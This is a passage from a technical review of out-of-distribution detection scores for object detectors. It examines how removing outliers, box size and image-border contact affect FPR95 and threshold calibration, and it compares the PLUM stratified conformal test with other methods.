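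Removing that tail has a predictable effect on FPR95. Suppose that there are 10,000 ID detections and the rule removes the 500 with the highest values of the score being tested. A threshold that keeps 95% of the other 9,500 accepts 9,025 detections, which is 90.25% of the original 10,000. The "without outliers" figure is therefore the same number that the researchers would have got by keeping every object and measuring at 90.25% recall. In general, if the rule removes a share r from the top of the tested score's own ranking, then

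effective recall = 0.95 × (1 − r)

With r at 4.8%, the effective recall is 90.4%. FPR95 falls in such a test whether or not the removed objects are atypical in any interesting sense. The earlier worked example has bell curves for typical and OOD objects and no atypical group, yet removing the top 4.8% of ID scores would lower FPR95 from 36% to 24%.

If the removal rule uses a quantity other than the tested score, some removed objects will have low scores. Let r be the share of objects removed, and a the share of those removed objects that the new threshold would have accepted. Recall over all the original objects is then 0.95 × (1 − r) + r × a. Removing objects at random makes a equal to 95% on average, so recall stays at 95% and FPR95 doesn't change. A fall in FPR95 is evidence that the removed objects scored higher than a random selection would have.

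If ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the effective recall can be estimated from the published rates. For kNN, the fall in FPR95 from 53.8% to 44.7% corresponds to lowering recall from 95% to 92.2%, so most of the gain could come from rejecting about three more known objects in every hundred. The same calculation gives a recall of 92.5% for BAM, 93.4% for SCALE, 93.8% for MSP and at least 94.8% for the other three scores. These estimates are rough because real scores won't follow the model exactly.

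For kNN to reach 92.2%, the rule must have removed at least 3% of the ID detections. The detector makes nearly 20,000 predictions on PASCAL-VOC, so 3% would be around 600 boxes and 4.8% about 960. The pre-trained detector mentioned earlier found a similar number of objects of unknown classes, 746, in the same ID images. Unlabelled objects such as camels could therefore make up a sizeable part of what the rule removed, along with badly fitting boxes and patches of background. The nine-point fall is the effect of removing all far-out detections, and removing only atypical objects of known classes, such as strange birds, would presumably reduce the error rate by less.

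### Does a distance-based rule favour distance-based scores?

He and colleagues cite the paper that introduced the kNN score for their outlier rule. If the rule uses the kNN distance itself, removing the outliers is almost certain to lower kNN's FPR95 by a large amount. The rule and the score would still not match exactly, because the rule is applied to each class separately, while the kNN threshold is the same for every class. An object can be unusually distant for a compact class, perhaps "bottle", and still have an ordinary distance compared with people or birds.

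Removing atypical objects would also help BAM. Wu and colleagues enlarge its regions, taking in the nearest outside vectors first, until the regions contain 95% of the ID vectors. Removing 500 far-out vectors from a set of 10,000 lowers the number the regions must contain from 9,500 to 9,025, so they stop growing sooner.

Mahalanobis distance fits this explanation less well. Although it is also a distance, it flagged only eight more OOD detections after removal, probably because the two distances differ on which objects are far away, as in the example of the five rare birds. A removal rule based on distance therefore favours scores that rank the known objects in a similar order, which not every distance-based score does.

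Removing atypical objects lowered MSP's FPR95 by 3.7 points and improved SCALE slightly more. MSP does not use distances, so its improvement means that objects with unusual features also tended to have low MSP confidence. Part of the effect of atypical objects is therefore shared between scores that use different information.

At the original threshold, energy accepts 95% of the known objects and 93.1% of the unknown ones, so it hardly separates the two groups. Lowering the threshold enough to reject another 1% of the known objects should then also reject roughly 1% of the unknown ones. If the removed objects had been the top 3% by energy score, FPR95 would have fallen by about three points, or some 50 detections. It fell by one detection, so the removed objects must have had fairly ordinary energy scores, and energy would have accepted about 95% of them. The top 5% of known objects by energy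 on this detector are mostly not the ones that lie far out in feature space.

A control would help to separate these explanations. He and colleagues could, for example, remove the same number of objects using each score in turn, or have people who had not seen the scores choose which to remove. Without such a control, the kNN and BAM falls are best treated as upper estimates of the effect of visually unusual objects, and the MSP fall as cleaner evidence that the effect exists.

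### Results with a fine-tuned detector

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on detectors that they had trained further to ignore unknown objects. They collected about 2,000 images of things that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and trained the detectors for 20 more passes on these and the original images together. Every object in the added images counted as background, so the detectors learned not to box it. On BDD100K, the extra training lowered ID detection accuracy by about one percentage point.

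The tests used two new OOD sets, each with 1,000 images from OpenImages. Near-OoD has objects that are similar to the known classes in appearance or meaning, while Far-OoD has clearly different objects or no recognisable object. An automatic pipeline discarded any image if a second detector found a known class in it or its existing labels included one. Known objects should therefore be counted as errors less often than in the older OpenImages set.

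Each cell below gives FPR95 with outliers, then without them. The numbers in the headings are counts of the OOD detections used to calculate the rates.

| Score | PASCAL-VOC, Near (326) | PASCAL-VOC, Far (131) | BDD100K, Near (133) | BDD100K, Far (85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 56.7% → 41.1% | 60.3% → 45.8% | 69.9% → 60.2% | 67.1% → 55.3% |
| BAM | 48.8% → 38.0% | 62.6% → 51.1% | 78.2% → 73.7% | 75.3% → 67.1% |
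| MSP | 76.1% → 67.5% | 76.3% → 67.2% | 87.2% → 72.9% | 81.2% → 74.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.6% → 57.7% | 78.6% → 69.5% | 75.9% → 68.4% | 91.8% → 82.4% |
| SCALE | 83.1% → 80.7% | 82.4% → 80.9% | 80.5% → 77.4% | 80.0% → 70.6% |
| Maximum logit | 91.1% → 89.9% | 90.8% → 90.1% | 86.5% → 86.5% | 87.1% → 87.1% |
| Energy | 91.4% → 90.5% | 90.8% → 90.8% | 88.0% → 87.2% | 87.1% → 87.1% |

Error rates mostly fall more than before, by 10 to 16 points for kNN, 7 to 14 for MSP and 7 to 9 for Mahalanobis distance. Energy again improves by at most one point. The drop for Mahalanobis distance is surprising because it was only half a point on the original detector. Further training alters the features, and the OOD images also differ, so it is unclear from the two experiments which of these made it more sensitive.

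The ranking of the scores also sometimes changes. On BDD100K with Near-OoD, MSP has the second-highest error rate of the seven scores with outliers and the third-lowest without them. On Far-OoD, Mahalanobis distance is the worst score with outliers but does better than energy and maximum logit without them. The score a paper recommends could therefore depend on which of the two sets of results it reports.

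However, these rankings are based on very few detections. An error rate near 60% has a standard error of about five points with 85 detections and nearly three with 326. One detection out of 85 changes the rate by 1.2 points. On Near-OoD, MSP's 14-point fall and kNN's 10-point fall differ by only six detections (19 against 13).

The falls in error rate are more certain than the rates themselves, because both thresholds apply to the same detections. For kNN on the smallest set, 10 of the 85 detections lie between the two thresholds, so the rate falls by 11.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater because boxes from the same image are not independent, but chance alone is a poor explanation for falls that appear in all four sets.

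Comparing the near and far sets also gives a rough check on the effective-recall estimate. For a given ID dataset, both sets use the same pair of thresholds, so they should give the same effective recall. Under the bell-curve model, kNN's drops in error rate correspond to recalls of 89.4% and 89.9% on PASCAL-VOC, and 91.6% and 90.9% on BDD100K. These pairs agree well and are close to the 90.4% expected from a box plot on exponentially distributed distances. The MSP estimates on BDD100K, 87% and 92%, agree much less well, so either could easily be off by a few points.

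### The threshold behind the reported counts

He and colleagues' final system combines the fine-tuned detector with an OOD check that uses the kNN score. They report how many unknown objects the system still accepts as known. On PASCAL-VOC with Near-OoD, the fine-tuned detector boxes 326 unknown objects. The published error rates are 56.75% with outliers and 41.10% without, which correspond to 185 and 134 accepted objects. The paper reports 134, which suggests that the system uses the threshold set without outliers.

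| ID dataset and OOD set | Original detector | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with kNN, as reported | Fine-tuned with kNN, outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, Near | 946 | 326 | 134 | 185 |
| PASCAL-VOC, Far | 440 | 131 | 60 | 79 |
| BDD100K, Near | 701 | 133 | 80 | 93 |
| BDD100K, Far | 666 | 85 | 47 | 57 |

All four reported counts match those obtained with the threshold set without outliers. With the usual threshold, the total reduction compared with the original detector would be 89% instead of 91% on BDD100K and 81% instead of 86% on PASCAL-VOC. The choice of threshold hardly affects the total reduction because most of it comes from fine-tuning.

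The choice of threshold matters more for judging the OOD check itself. On PASCAL-VOC, the fine-tuned detector still draws boxes around 457 unknown objects across the two sets. The kNN check flags 263 of them (58%) with the reported threshold, but only 193 (42%) if the outliers are kept when setting the threshold. On BDD100K, it flags 91 of 218 with the reported threshold and 68 with the outliers kept. Comparing this check with one from another paper would require knowing which threshold each used.

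The counts for the original detector with kNN may have the same origin. That system accepts 443 of 946 objects on Near-OoD and 174 of 440 on Far-OoD, or 44.5% overall. In the main experiment, the same detector and score had an FPR95 of 44.7% without outliers and 53.8% with them. The two evaluations use different images, so the match with the 44.7% figure is only suggestive.

The lower threshold also rejects more known objects, and a count of accepted unknown objects does not include these errors. Among 20,000 known objects, each percentage point of lost recall adds 200 false alarms. If the effective recall is around 90%, the check would flag about one in ten of all known objects rather than one in twenty.

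### The same scores on other detectors

Energy does much better than Mahalanobis distance on Faster R-CNN but worse on YOLO. On PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages, energy has an FPR95 of 93.1% in He and colleagues' YOLO test and 59.7% in Lee and colleagues' Faster R-CNN test. The corresponding figures for Mahalanobis distance are 84.6% and 97.6%.

The table below adds results with PASCAL-VOC as the ID dataset. Montoya and colleagues also divide their OOD images into near and far sets, but their sets differ from those of He and colleagues. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the near set and the second is for the far set.

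| Detector | Study | OOD images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | He and colleagues | OpenImages | 71.6% | 93.1% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| YOLOv8 | Montoya and colleagues | OpenImages, near / far | 67.4% / 74.4% | 96.1% / 92.4% | – | – |
| Faster R-CNN | Lee and colleagues | OpenImages | 74.6% | 59.7% | 97.6% | 60.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | Montoya and colleagues | OpenImages, near / far | 90.4% / 87.9% | 57.9% / 52.6% | 94.6% / 95.9% | – |
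| Faster R-CNN, fine-tuned | He and colleagues | Near-OoD / Far-OoD | 68.4% / 78.7% | 60.6% / 56.2% | 50.0% / 56.4% | 59.1% / 42.4% |
| RT-DETR | Montoya and colleagues | OpenImages, near / far | 79.0% / 67.3% | 96.3% / 96.7% | 32.6% / 29.9% | – |
| RT-DETR, fine-tuned | He and colleagues | Near-OoD / Far-OoD | 70.4% / 67.8% | 98.0% / 96.7% | 48.7% / 52.9% | 40.0% / 48.7% |

Energy gives the most consistent results in the table. Its FPR95 is between 52% and 61% on Faster R-CNN in three studies, and above 90% on every YOLO model and on RT-DETR, a fast detector of the DETR family. MSP does worse than energy on Faster R-CNN but better on YOLO and RT-DETR.

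The confidence cut-off could explain this pattern. Faster R-CNN filters its boxes by the same quantity that MSP uses. YOLO filters them by the largest sigmoid probability, which ranks boxes in the same order as maximum logit and nearly the same order as energy. When an OOD score ranks boxes as the cut-off does, it has a ceiling, because the cut-off removes the boxes that would score higher. The threshold for 95% recall then tends to lie just below the ceiling, which leaves only a narrow range of higher scores for unknown objects. This would also explain why removing far-out objects does not lower the error rate for energy on YOLO. The 5% of boxes with the highest energy-based OOD scores would be those that barely passed the cut-off, whatever their features. No study in the table tests this explanation by varying the cut-off.

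The FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance varies much more, even on one type of detector. On Faster R-CNN, it is about 95% or higher in two studies and 50% to 56% in the third. The studies may compute the distance from different features. Lee and colleagues tested one version of the distance at several layers of the same Faster R-CNN. With a single threshold for all boxes, FPR95 against OpenImages was 98.2% at the first fully connected layer of the box head, 81.3% at the end of the backbone and 66.5% at the logits. For RT-DETR, He and colleagues ran their OOD checks on the raw logits, while Montoya and colleagues used the features one layer earlier.

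The kNN results are less steady than they look. On Deformable DETR, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 94.5% for kNN on PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages, even though they chose the best number of neighbours for each OOD set.

Changing only part of a detector can affect error rates as much as removing outliers does. Wu and colleagues tested BAM with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K against OpenImages, without removing outliers. When they replaced the ResNet-50 backbone with the deeper ResNet-101, BAM's FPR95 fell from 31.3% to 8.5%, a bigger change than any He and colleagues got by removing outliers.

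The evaluation procedures also differ. He et al. use YOLO's default confidence cut-off of 0.25 and get 1,717 OOD detections, while Lee et al. use 0.5728 on a different probability scale and get 2,171. Lee et al. and Montoya et al. both used the Faster R-CNN that Du et al. released, yet their MSP results are 13 to 16 points apart. The two papers chose the cut-off by different criteria, and Montoya et al. cleaned and extended the OOD images. These differences between papers are comparable to the largest effects of removing outliers, so only comparisons within one study, such as the with-and-without experiment, can measure those effects.

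(The table leaves out the fine-tuned results on BDD100K because the journal version prints identical rates for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR. The detection counts match the RT-DETR rates. From the counts, kNN's FPR95 on Faster R-CNN should be 52.5% on Near-OoD and 69.0% on Far-OoD.)

He and colleagues published the comparison with and without outliers only for YOLO. Their journal version gives one set of rates each for Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, without indicating whether outliers were included. The near-zero effect on energy may therefore be specific to detectors on which energy barely works. If removing outliers on Faster R-CNN lowered energy's effective recall to 92.2%, as it seems to have done for kNN on YOLO, energy's FPR95 would fall from 59.7% to about 51% under the bell-curve model. If the outliers have ordinary energy scores on Faster R-CNN, as on YOLO, FPR95 would remain at 59.7%.

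## How do box size and the image border affect the scores of known objects?

A detection with a high OOD score on an ID image may contain a strange object or an ordinary one in an awkward view. An ordinary car, for example, can score high because it covers only a few dozen pixels or because the image border cuts it in half. It then counts toward the 5% of ID detections allowed beyond the threshold, just as a strange object would. The detector reports the size and position of every box, so a check can account for both.

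### How a small or cut-off view changes the features

An object is commonly considered small if it covers at most 32 × 32 pixels. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, notes that so few pixels make it harder for a network to extract useful features. A ResNet-50 backbone also halves the resolution five times, so its last feature map has one position for each 32 × 32 patch. A small box's features therefore come from very few positions, which also respond to the object's surroundings.

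The effect of an object's surroundings is less clear. *Lost in Context* (2024) found that image classifiers relied on context to a similar degree for objects covering 30–50% of an image and objects covering less than 20%. But a distant car often covers less than 1% of a driving scene, so this result may not apply to objects that small.

To compute features near the border, the network needs pixels from outside the image, and it usually fills them in with zeros. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the resulting distortion spreads inward from layer to layer. The paper's traffic-light detector gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7% when it fell in an affected band. Shifting the image up or down restored a high score, and using mirrored values instead of zeros made the scores much more even.

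Wloka and Tsotsos (2020), in *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, separated the effect of position from that of missing parts. They pasted objects into large photographs and moved the crop so that the same whole object appeared at different distances from the border. They tested Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. For objects 40 pixels long, the detection rate was 10 to 15 percentage points lower even some way in from the border, and the deficit extended up to 75 pixels inward. For objects 144 pixels long, the detection rate fell by less than two points even in the corner. Confidence followed a similar pattern. A large object at the border therefore probably gets a lower score mainly when the frame cuts off part of it.

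The same detector confidence can also correspond to different precision for different boxes. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) found in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* that the gap between confidence and precision grew towards the image border and varied with box width and height. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* that such differences between sizes lower a detector's expected average precision, the standard measure of its accuracy. Correcting the confidence separately in three size groups raised one detector's mean average precision from 40.1 to 40.4. The gain is small, but MSP uses the same confidence as its score.

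### An example with two box sizes

Lee and colleagues use invented scores to show how box size can affect a threshold. Half of the known objects and half of the unknown ones are in small boxes, and the rest are in large ones. The scores in each of the four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At both sizes, unknown objects score 2 higher on average than known ones, but small boxes score about 10 higher than comparable large ones.

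| | Small boxes | Large boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, ID | 10 | 0 |
| Average score, OOD | 12 | 2 |
| False alarms with one threshold, 11.28 | 10% | About 0% |
| OOD objects accepted with one threshold | 24% | About 100% |
| False alarms with separate thresholds, 11.64 and 1.64 | 5% | 5% |
| OOD objects accepted with separate thresholds | 36% | 36% |

The single threshold keeps 95% of all known objects, but the ones it rejects are all in small boxes, and it accepts every large unknown object. Overall, it accepts 62% of unknown objects (FPR95). Using a separate threshold for each box size lowers FPR95 to 36%. The improvement comes entirely from large boxes, since the separate thresholds accept more small unknown objects than the single threshold does.

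AUROC rises from 71 to 92 when only boxes of the same size are compared, which means the unknown object scores higher than the known one in 92% of those pairs. When the sizes differ, a large unknown object almost never outscores a small known one, and a small unknown object almost always outscores a large known one. The unknown object therefore scores higher in 50% of these mixed pairs, which make up half of the total and lower the overall AUROC to 71. In the real PASCAL-VOC tests with Faster R-CNN, about 83% of the pairs compare boxes that differ in size or border contact.

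### Comparing a box with its own kind

Lee and colleagues treat each decision as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the box covers an object of a known class. The check compares the box's score with a null distribution, the distribution of scores among known objects, and flags the box if its score is too unusual. A conventional check uses one null distribution for all boxes, while the stratified test uses a separate one for each stratum, a group of boxes that are similar in size and either all touch the image border or all do not.

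The test uses four size levels, taken from the detector's rule for assigning boxes to feature grids of different resolutions. Combining these levels with whether the box touches the image border gives eight strata. For a new box in stratum g, the test computes the conformal p-value described earlier using only the n_g reference boxes in that stratum. It flags the box if p is at most α, the accepted false-alarm rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls the general technique Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the data into groups and guarantees a chosen error rate within each.

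The guarantee requires the new known object and the reference boxes in its stratum to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of their scores is equally likely. The new box then has the same chance of taking any of the n_g + 1 places in the ranking. The test flags only the outermost α(n_g + 1) places, rounded down, so

P(false alarm in stratum g) ≤ ⌊α(n_g + 1)⌋ / (n_g + 1) ≤ α

On PASCAL-VOC, the stratum of small border boxes has 217 reference boxes, so a 5% test flags only the outermost 10 of 218 places, or 4.6%. On BDD100K, the stratum of the largest boxes away from the border has only 68 reference boxes, so at α = 1% the number of flagged places rounds down to zero and the test cannot flag any box there.

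Exchangeability does not strictly hold in practice. The reference boxes come from the detector's training images, and the detector may place those objects closer to their classes than it places new objects. New objects from known classes would then look more foreign than they are. The analysis also treats boxes from the same image as independent.

A second bound applies when the reference boxes differ from new ones. It limits the false-alarm rate to α + δ. At any score in the tail, the share of new known objects beyond that score may exceed the share of reference boxes beyond it, and δ is the largest such excess. With one distribution for all boxes, δ reached 27.0 points on PASCAL-VOC and 49.1 on BDD100K, compared with at most 3.0 and 5.2 with the full stratified method. Lee and colleagues also checked every stratum of two detectors at three false-alarm levels, 93 combinations in all. None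 had more false alarms than chance would explain if the boxes were exchangeable, but 23 had fewer than chance would explain. When exchangeability fails, the test therefore seems mostly to accept too many boxes.

### PLUM step by step

PLUM applies the stratified test to a Mahalanobis distance. It uses no unknown objects and trains no further network.

1. Pool the features inside the box from the last stage of the backbone.
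2. Scale this vector to length one.
3. Compute its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean.
4. Subtract the distance expected for a box of that area. Even within a stratum, distance drifts with size, so PLUM fits a straight line of distance against the logarithm of the area for each stratum and keeps only the difference from the line.
5. Rank this difference among those of the reference boxes in the same stratum, and flag the box if p is at most α.

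The reference boxes come from training images that PLUM does not use to compute the class means, the covariance or the lines. If the boxes came from the same images, the distances would already be adapted to them, and the bound would not apply.

The table shows how adding each part of the comparison to the same backbone distance affects results on Faster R-CNN. FPR95 is averaged over the two OOD sets, and the false-alarm columns give the lowest and highest rates among the strata at a 5% target.

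| Comparison group | PASCAL-VOC false alarms | PASCAL-VOC FPR95 | BDD100K false alarms | BDD100K FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 0.05–20.1% | 80.2% | 0.0–36.6% | 38.8% |
| Same size level | 2.5–6.3% | 40.7% | 3.4–36.2% | 19.3% |
| Same size level and border contact | 0.8–7.4% | 41.1% | 2.6–5.3% | 22.0% |
| PLUM, with the size correction | 0.8–7.5% | 36.7% | 2.6–5.8% | 19.1% |

Size accounts for nearly all of the fall in FPR95. Separating the border boxes makes FPR95 slightly worse on both datasets, but without it the worst BDD100K stratum still has a false alarm rate of 36.2%. The remaining 7.5% on PASCAL-VOC comes from a stratum of 544 border boxes with 362 reference boxes, where chance alone could produce anything from 2.4% to 8.1%.

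PLUM rejects about as many known objects overall as a single threshold does, but it spreads these false alarms more evenly. An ordinary small aeroplane may now pass, while a large known object that used to pass is flagged.

Stratifying also doesn't restore information missing from the image. Against MS-COCO, PLUM's AUROC is 84.8 among the smallest PASCAL-VOC boxes away from the border and 94.2 among those two size levels up. Among boxes of that larger size at the border, it is 88.6.

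### The worst stratum for each score

The uneven false alarms are not peculiar to backbone distances. Lee and colleagues set one threshold for each score to keep 95% of the known objects, then found the highest false-alarm rate in any stratum with at least 200 ID detections:

| Score | PASCAL-VOC | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 12.9% | 46.0% |
| Energy | 12.6% | 52.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 10.4% | 13.5% |
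| kNN distance | 10.5% | 22.7% |
| VOS | 14.2% | 66.8% |
| PLUM | 7.5% | 5.8% |

On BDD100K, the check with energy flags more than half of the known objects in one stratum, although it flags only 5% overall. This happens because 87% of the ID detections are in another of the eight strata, small boxes away from the border, and these largely determine the threshold. If energy is used on a driving detector, its 95% overall recall is therefore a poor guide to its recall on large vehicles or objects at the edge of the view.

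False-alarm rates measure only how a score's mistakes are spread among known objects, so an even rate across strata doesn't mean the score is good. Random scores would reject about 5% of every stratum. On PASCAL-VOC, Mahalanobis distance has a lower worst-stratum false-alarm rate than MSP or energy, but it accepts about 97% of the unknown objects.

### How much depends on the layer

PLUM also reads an earlier layer than the usual Mahalanobis score, which takes the features just before the class logits. Lee and colleagues argue that the layers after the backbone only need to tell the known classes apart, so they have no reason to keep details that would distinguish a zebra from every known class. Their comparison uses the same distance at several layers of Faster R-CNN, with AUROC averaged over the two OOD sets:

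| Layer | PASCAL-VOC, all boxes | PASCAL-VOC, PLUM ranking | BDD100K, all boxes | BDD100K, PLUM ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the backbone | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| First fully connected layer | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
| Second fully connected layer | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Class logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

On PASCAL-VOC, changing the ranking at the second fully connected layer adds 6.5 points, and moving to the backbone without changing the ranking adds 15.7. Doing both adds 34.5, more than the two separate gains combined. The backbone distance contains useful information about unknown objects, but on this dataset differences in box size and border contact hide much of it.

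PLUM's ranking helps at some layers, but it lowers AUROC for the logits on both datasets and for the second fully connected layer on BDD100K. Its good benchmark results therefore don't show that stratifying MSP or energy would lower their FPR95, though stratifying should still even out their false alarms.

The layer also affects how a score responds to a badly placed box. The random-shift test described earlier barely affected PLUM, but Lee and colleagues found that it lowered the AUROC of the usual Mahalanobis score by 8 to 16 points. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) describes a related problem in detectors with an explicit "unknown" class, where small shifts around an object's boundary can abruptly change a prediction from known to unknown. An ordinary object could therefore get a high OOD score because the detector drew its box slightly too wide.

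### Is border contact evidence or an artefact?

On Deformable DETR with BDD100K as the ID dataset, PLUM's ranking gives worse results than using one distribution for all boxes. Average AUROC falls from 95.8 to 94.4, and FPR95 rises from 24.6% to 28.3%. Comparing only boxes of the same size level improves FPR95 to 20.5%, so size is not responsible. The results get worse when the comparison also takes the border into account.

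Only 2.7% of the ID detections in this test touch the border, compared with 31.7% of the OOD detections from MS-COCO and 33.8% of those from OpenImages. Border contact alone would therefore separate ID from OOD detections with an AUROC of about 65. Boxes at the border also tend to have large distances whether or not the object is known. At a single 5% threshold, the distance check rejects 16.8% of the known objects at the border and 4.6% of the others. Touching the border thus makes unknown objects easier to flag as OOD in these tests, and ranking within strata removes that advantage. With this ranking, AUROC for OOD objects at the border falls from 95.3 to 90.3 with MS-COCO and from 97.2 to 94.0 with OpenImages, while AUROC for the other OOD objects rises slightly.

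Whether the check should keep this advantage depends on where the difference comes from. The known objects come from cameras mounted in cars, while the unknown ones come from general photographs, where a person has chosen the framing. Labels in other datasets suggest that general photographs cut off more objects than driving footage does. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), which consists of web photographs, reports that 25.09% of its training boxes contain truncated objects. In *D²-City* (2019), a collection of dashcam videos, 5.71% do. In one video subset of *BDD100K* (2018), another driving dataset, about 12% of the object outlines are marked as truncated. Truncation labels and border contact are not quite the same measure, however.

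The detector may widen the gap by boxing some objects and not others. Wloka and Tsotsos found that labelled objects in MS-COCO lie mostly near the centre and rarely along the border, yet almost a third of the OOD detections touch the border, which is somewhat surprising. A driving detector may be more likely to mistake a large object cut off by the border for a vehicle than to box a small object in the middle.

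Under both explanations, the link between border contact and unknown objects is an artefact of the benchmark. These figures give no evidence that an object at the edge of a dashcam's view is more likely to belong to an unknown class. Küppers and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who suddenly steps into view from the roadside. A check that treats border contact as suspicious would tend to flag that pedestrian as unknown. Using border contact could be justified if unknown objects on real roads appeared at the border unusually often, but only images from those roads could show whether they do.

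Border contact is one of several differences between the datasets. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) shows that modern networks can easily learn to tell which dataset an image comes from. Montoya and colleagues compared the benchmark's images using CLIP, a network trained on images and text, and found that BDD100K is less similar to its OOD sets than PASCAL-VOC is.

Caldarella, Ricci and Aljundi (2023), in *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop*, trained a detector on PASCAL-VOC and took both the known and unknown test objects from MS-COCO. Compared with the standard test, FPR95 rose from 49.1% to 81.7% for VOS, from 64.3% to 70.1% for energy, and from 74.3% to 81.6% for MSP. They conclude that the standard test, which takes known and unknown objects from different datasets, rewards methods for recognising a change of dataset.

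Lee and colleagues found much less of a problem for VOS in a narrower test. They also took the known objects from MS-COCO, but counted only boxes that matched a labelled object of the predicted class. VOS's AUROC changed by 0.1 points and PLUM's by 0.6, while that of SAFE, which runs a small trained network on the detector's features, fell by 28.4. The result for VOS may differ because this test excludes bad boxes and wrong classes, which are likely to be more common on unfamiliar images.

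PLUM has this problem too. Lee and colleagues separately scored background patches the same size as the detected boxes. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of about 50 on these patches. PLUM's AUROC was within six points of 50 in three of the four dataset pairings, but it was 73.5 on PASCAL-VOC against OpenImages. Part of PLUM's low FPR95 on that pairing, 29.25%, is probably due to differences between the images rather than between the objects.

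### Strange objects in ordinary boxes

Strata group boxes by properties computed from their coordinates, so they do not account for an object's rare shape or colour. A kiwi in a medium-sized box is compared with other known objects in medium-sized boxes, most of which look nothing like a kiwi, so it may still have one of the largest distances. This can happen even when the bound holds, because the bound limits only the average false-alarm rate in a stratum, not the rate for each kind of object.

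Stratifying by box size could even increase false alarms for some atypical objects. In the two-size example, a strange bird in a large box with a score of 4 passes the single threshold of 11.28 but fails the large-box threshold of 1.64. The single threshold accepts this bird only because it accepts nearly every large box, including those around unknown objects. A strange bird in a small box would be slightly less likely to be flagged, because the small-box threshold is higher than the single one.

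Lee and colleagues did not measure false alarms on atypical objects separately, so we don't know how many of the boxes that PLUM still rejects contain atypical objects. If atypical and typical objects with the same size level and border contact still had different false-alarm rates, neither factor could explain the difference.

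## Should evaluations remove atypical objects, keep them or judge them separately?

A benchmark can exclude atypical objects, such as an unusual-looking bird, count them like any other in-distribution object, or report results on them separately. This choice can change which out-of-distribution detection method looks best, even though the detector and each object's score stay the same. If a team uses the evaluation's threshold in a product, the choice also changes which objects the product flags.

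### The case for removal

Someone comparing two scores usually wants to know how well each one separates ordinary known objects from unknown ones, but a few atypical known objects can obscure this. In the earlier bell-curve example, FPR95 rises from 36% with typical objects only to 73% once 5% of the known objects are atypical, even though the score separates the other 95% just as well as before. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each score on both the original dataset and a version without the outliers, which adds a second number to the usual one.

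The added number is easy to misread, however, because removing high-scoring known objects has much the same effect as measuring at a lower recall. Part of any improvement therefore comes from a looser standard. A reader who only wants to limit the tail's influence can use AUROC, which barely changes in the same example, or the error rate at 90% recall, and neither needs a removal rule. Somebody still has to look at the boxes to find out whether the tail consists of strange birds, unlabelled camels or bad boxes.

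### The case for keeping them

Atypical birds are still birds, and the detector will encounter more of them after deployment. In the example, a threshold set only on typical objects gives a recall of 90.3% on the full mixture instead of the intended 95%. In a driving dataset, the atypical objects might include a pedestrian in a bulky costume or a rider on a recumbent bicycle. If the car's software gives less weight to flagged labels, the harm from the lower threshold falls on the road users least familiar to the detector. A false alarm causes only a delay if the software responds to every flag by slowing the car. The published reductions in FPR95 are reported without the corresponding recall on atypical objects, so they don't show how large this harm is.

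Keeping atypical objects in the evaluation does little to prevent their rejection, though. In the example, the check still rejects 92% of them at the higher threshold. Accepting 95% of them would require a threshold of about 5.64, at which the check also accepts almost every unknown object. Because the score places atypical objects beyond most unknown objects, no threshold can treat both correctly. Including the atypical objects makes the 95% figure accurate, but handling them correctly requires a different score.

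### Cleaning and trimming

Bashari and colleagues compare two ways of removing outliers from a reference set. Naive-Trim deletes the m highest-scoring reference objects without checking whether they are outliers, where m is a guess at the number of outliers. In Label-Trim, people label the m highest-scoring objects, and the method deletes only the actual outliers.

They tested both in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Label-Trim could use up to 50 labels. Naive-Trim was given the true number of outliers, which a user would not normally know. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate, then the share of test outliers detected as a multiple of the share detected without cleaning.

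| Treatment of the reference set | 1% outliers | 3% outliers | 5% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8%, 1.00 | 0.5%, 1.00 | 0.4%, 1.00 |
| Naive-Trim | 1.7%, 1.66 | 2.7%, 2.79 | 3.6%, 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.52 | 0.8%, 1.79 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.55 | 0.9%, 1.96 |

Naive-Trim yields far more detections than even a perfectly clean reference set, but only by raising false alarms to 3.6 times the target. After the top 5% of the reference set is removed, a 1% target rejects about 6% of the original set, and more than half of those rejections are false alarms among inliers. An FPR95 "without outliers" has the same problem, because it includes the extra detections but not the extra false alarms.

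Label-Trim keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the target and still gets most of the available gain. The alternative of using the 50 labels on a small random sample and keeping only its inliers detected nothing, because 50 reference objects are too few for a test at the 1% level to flag anything.

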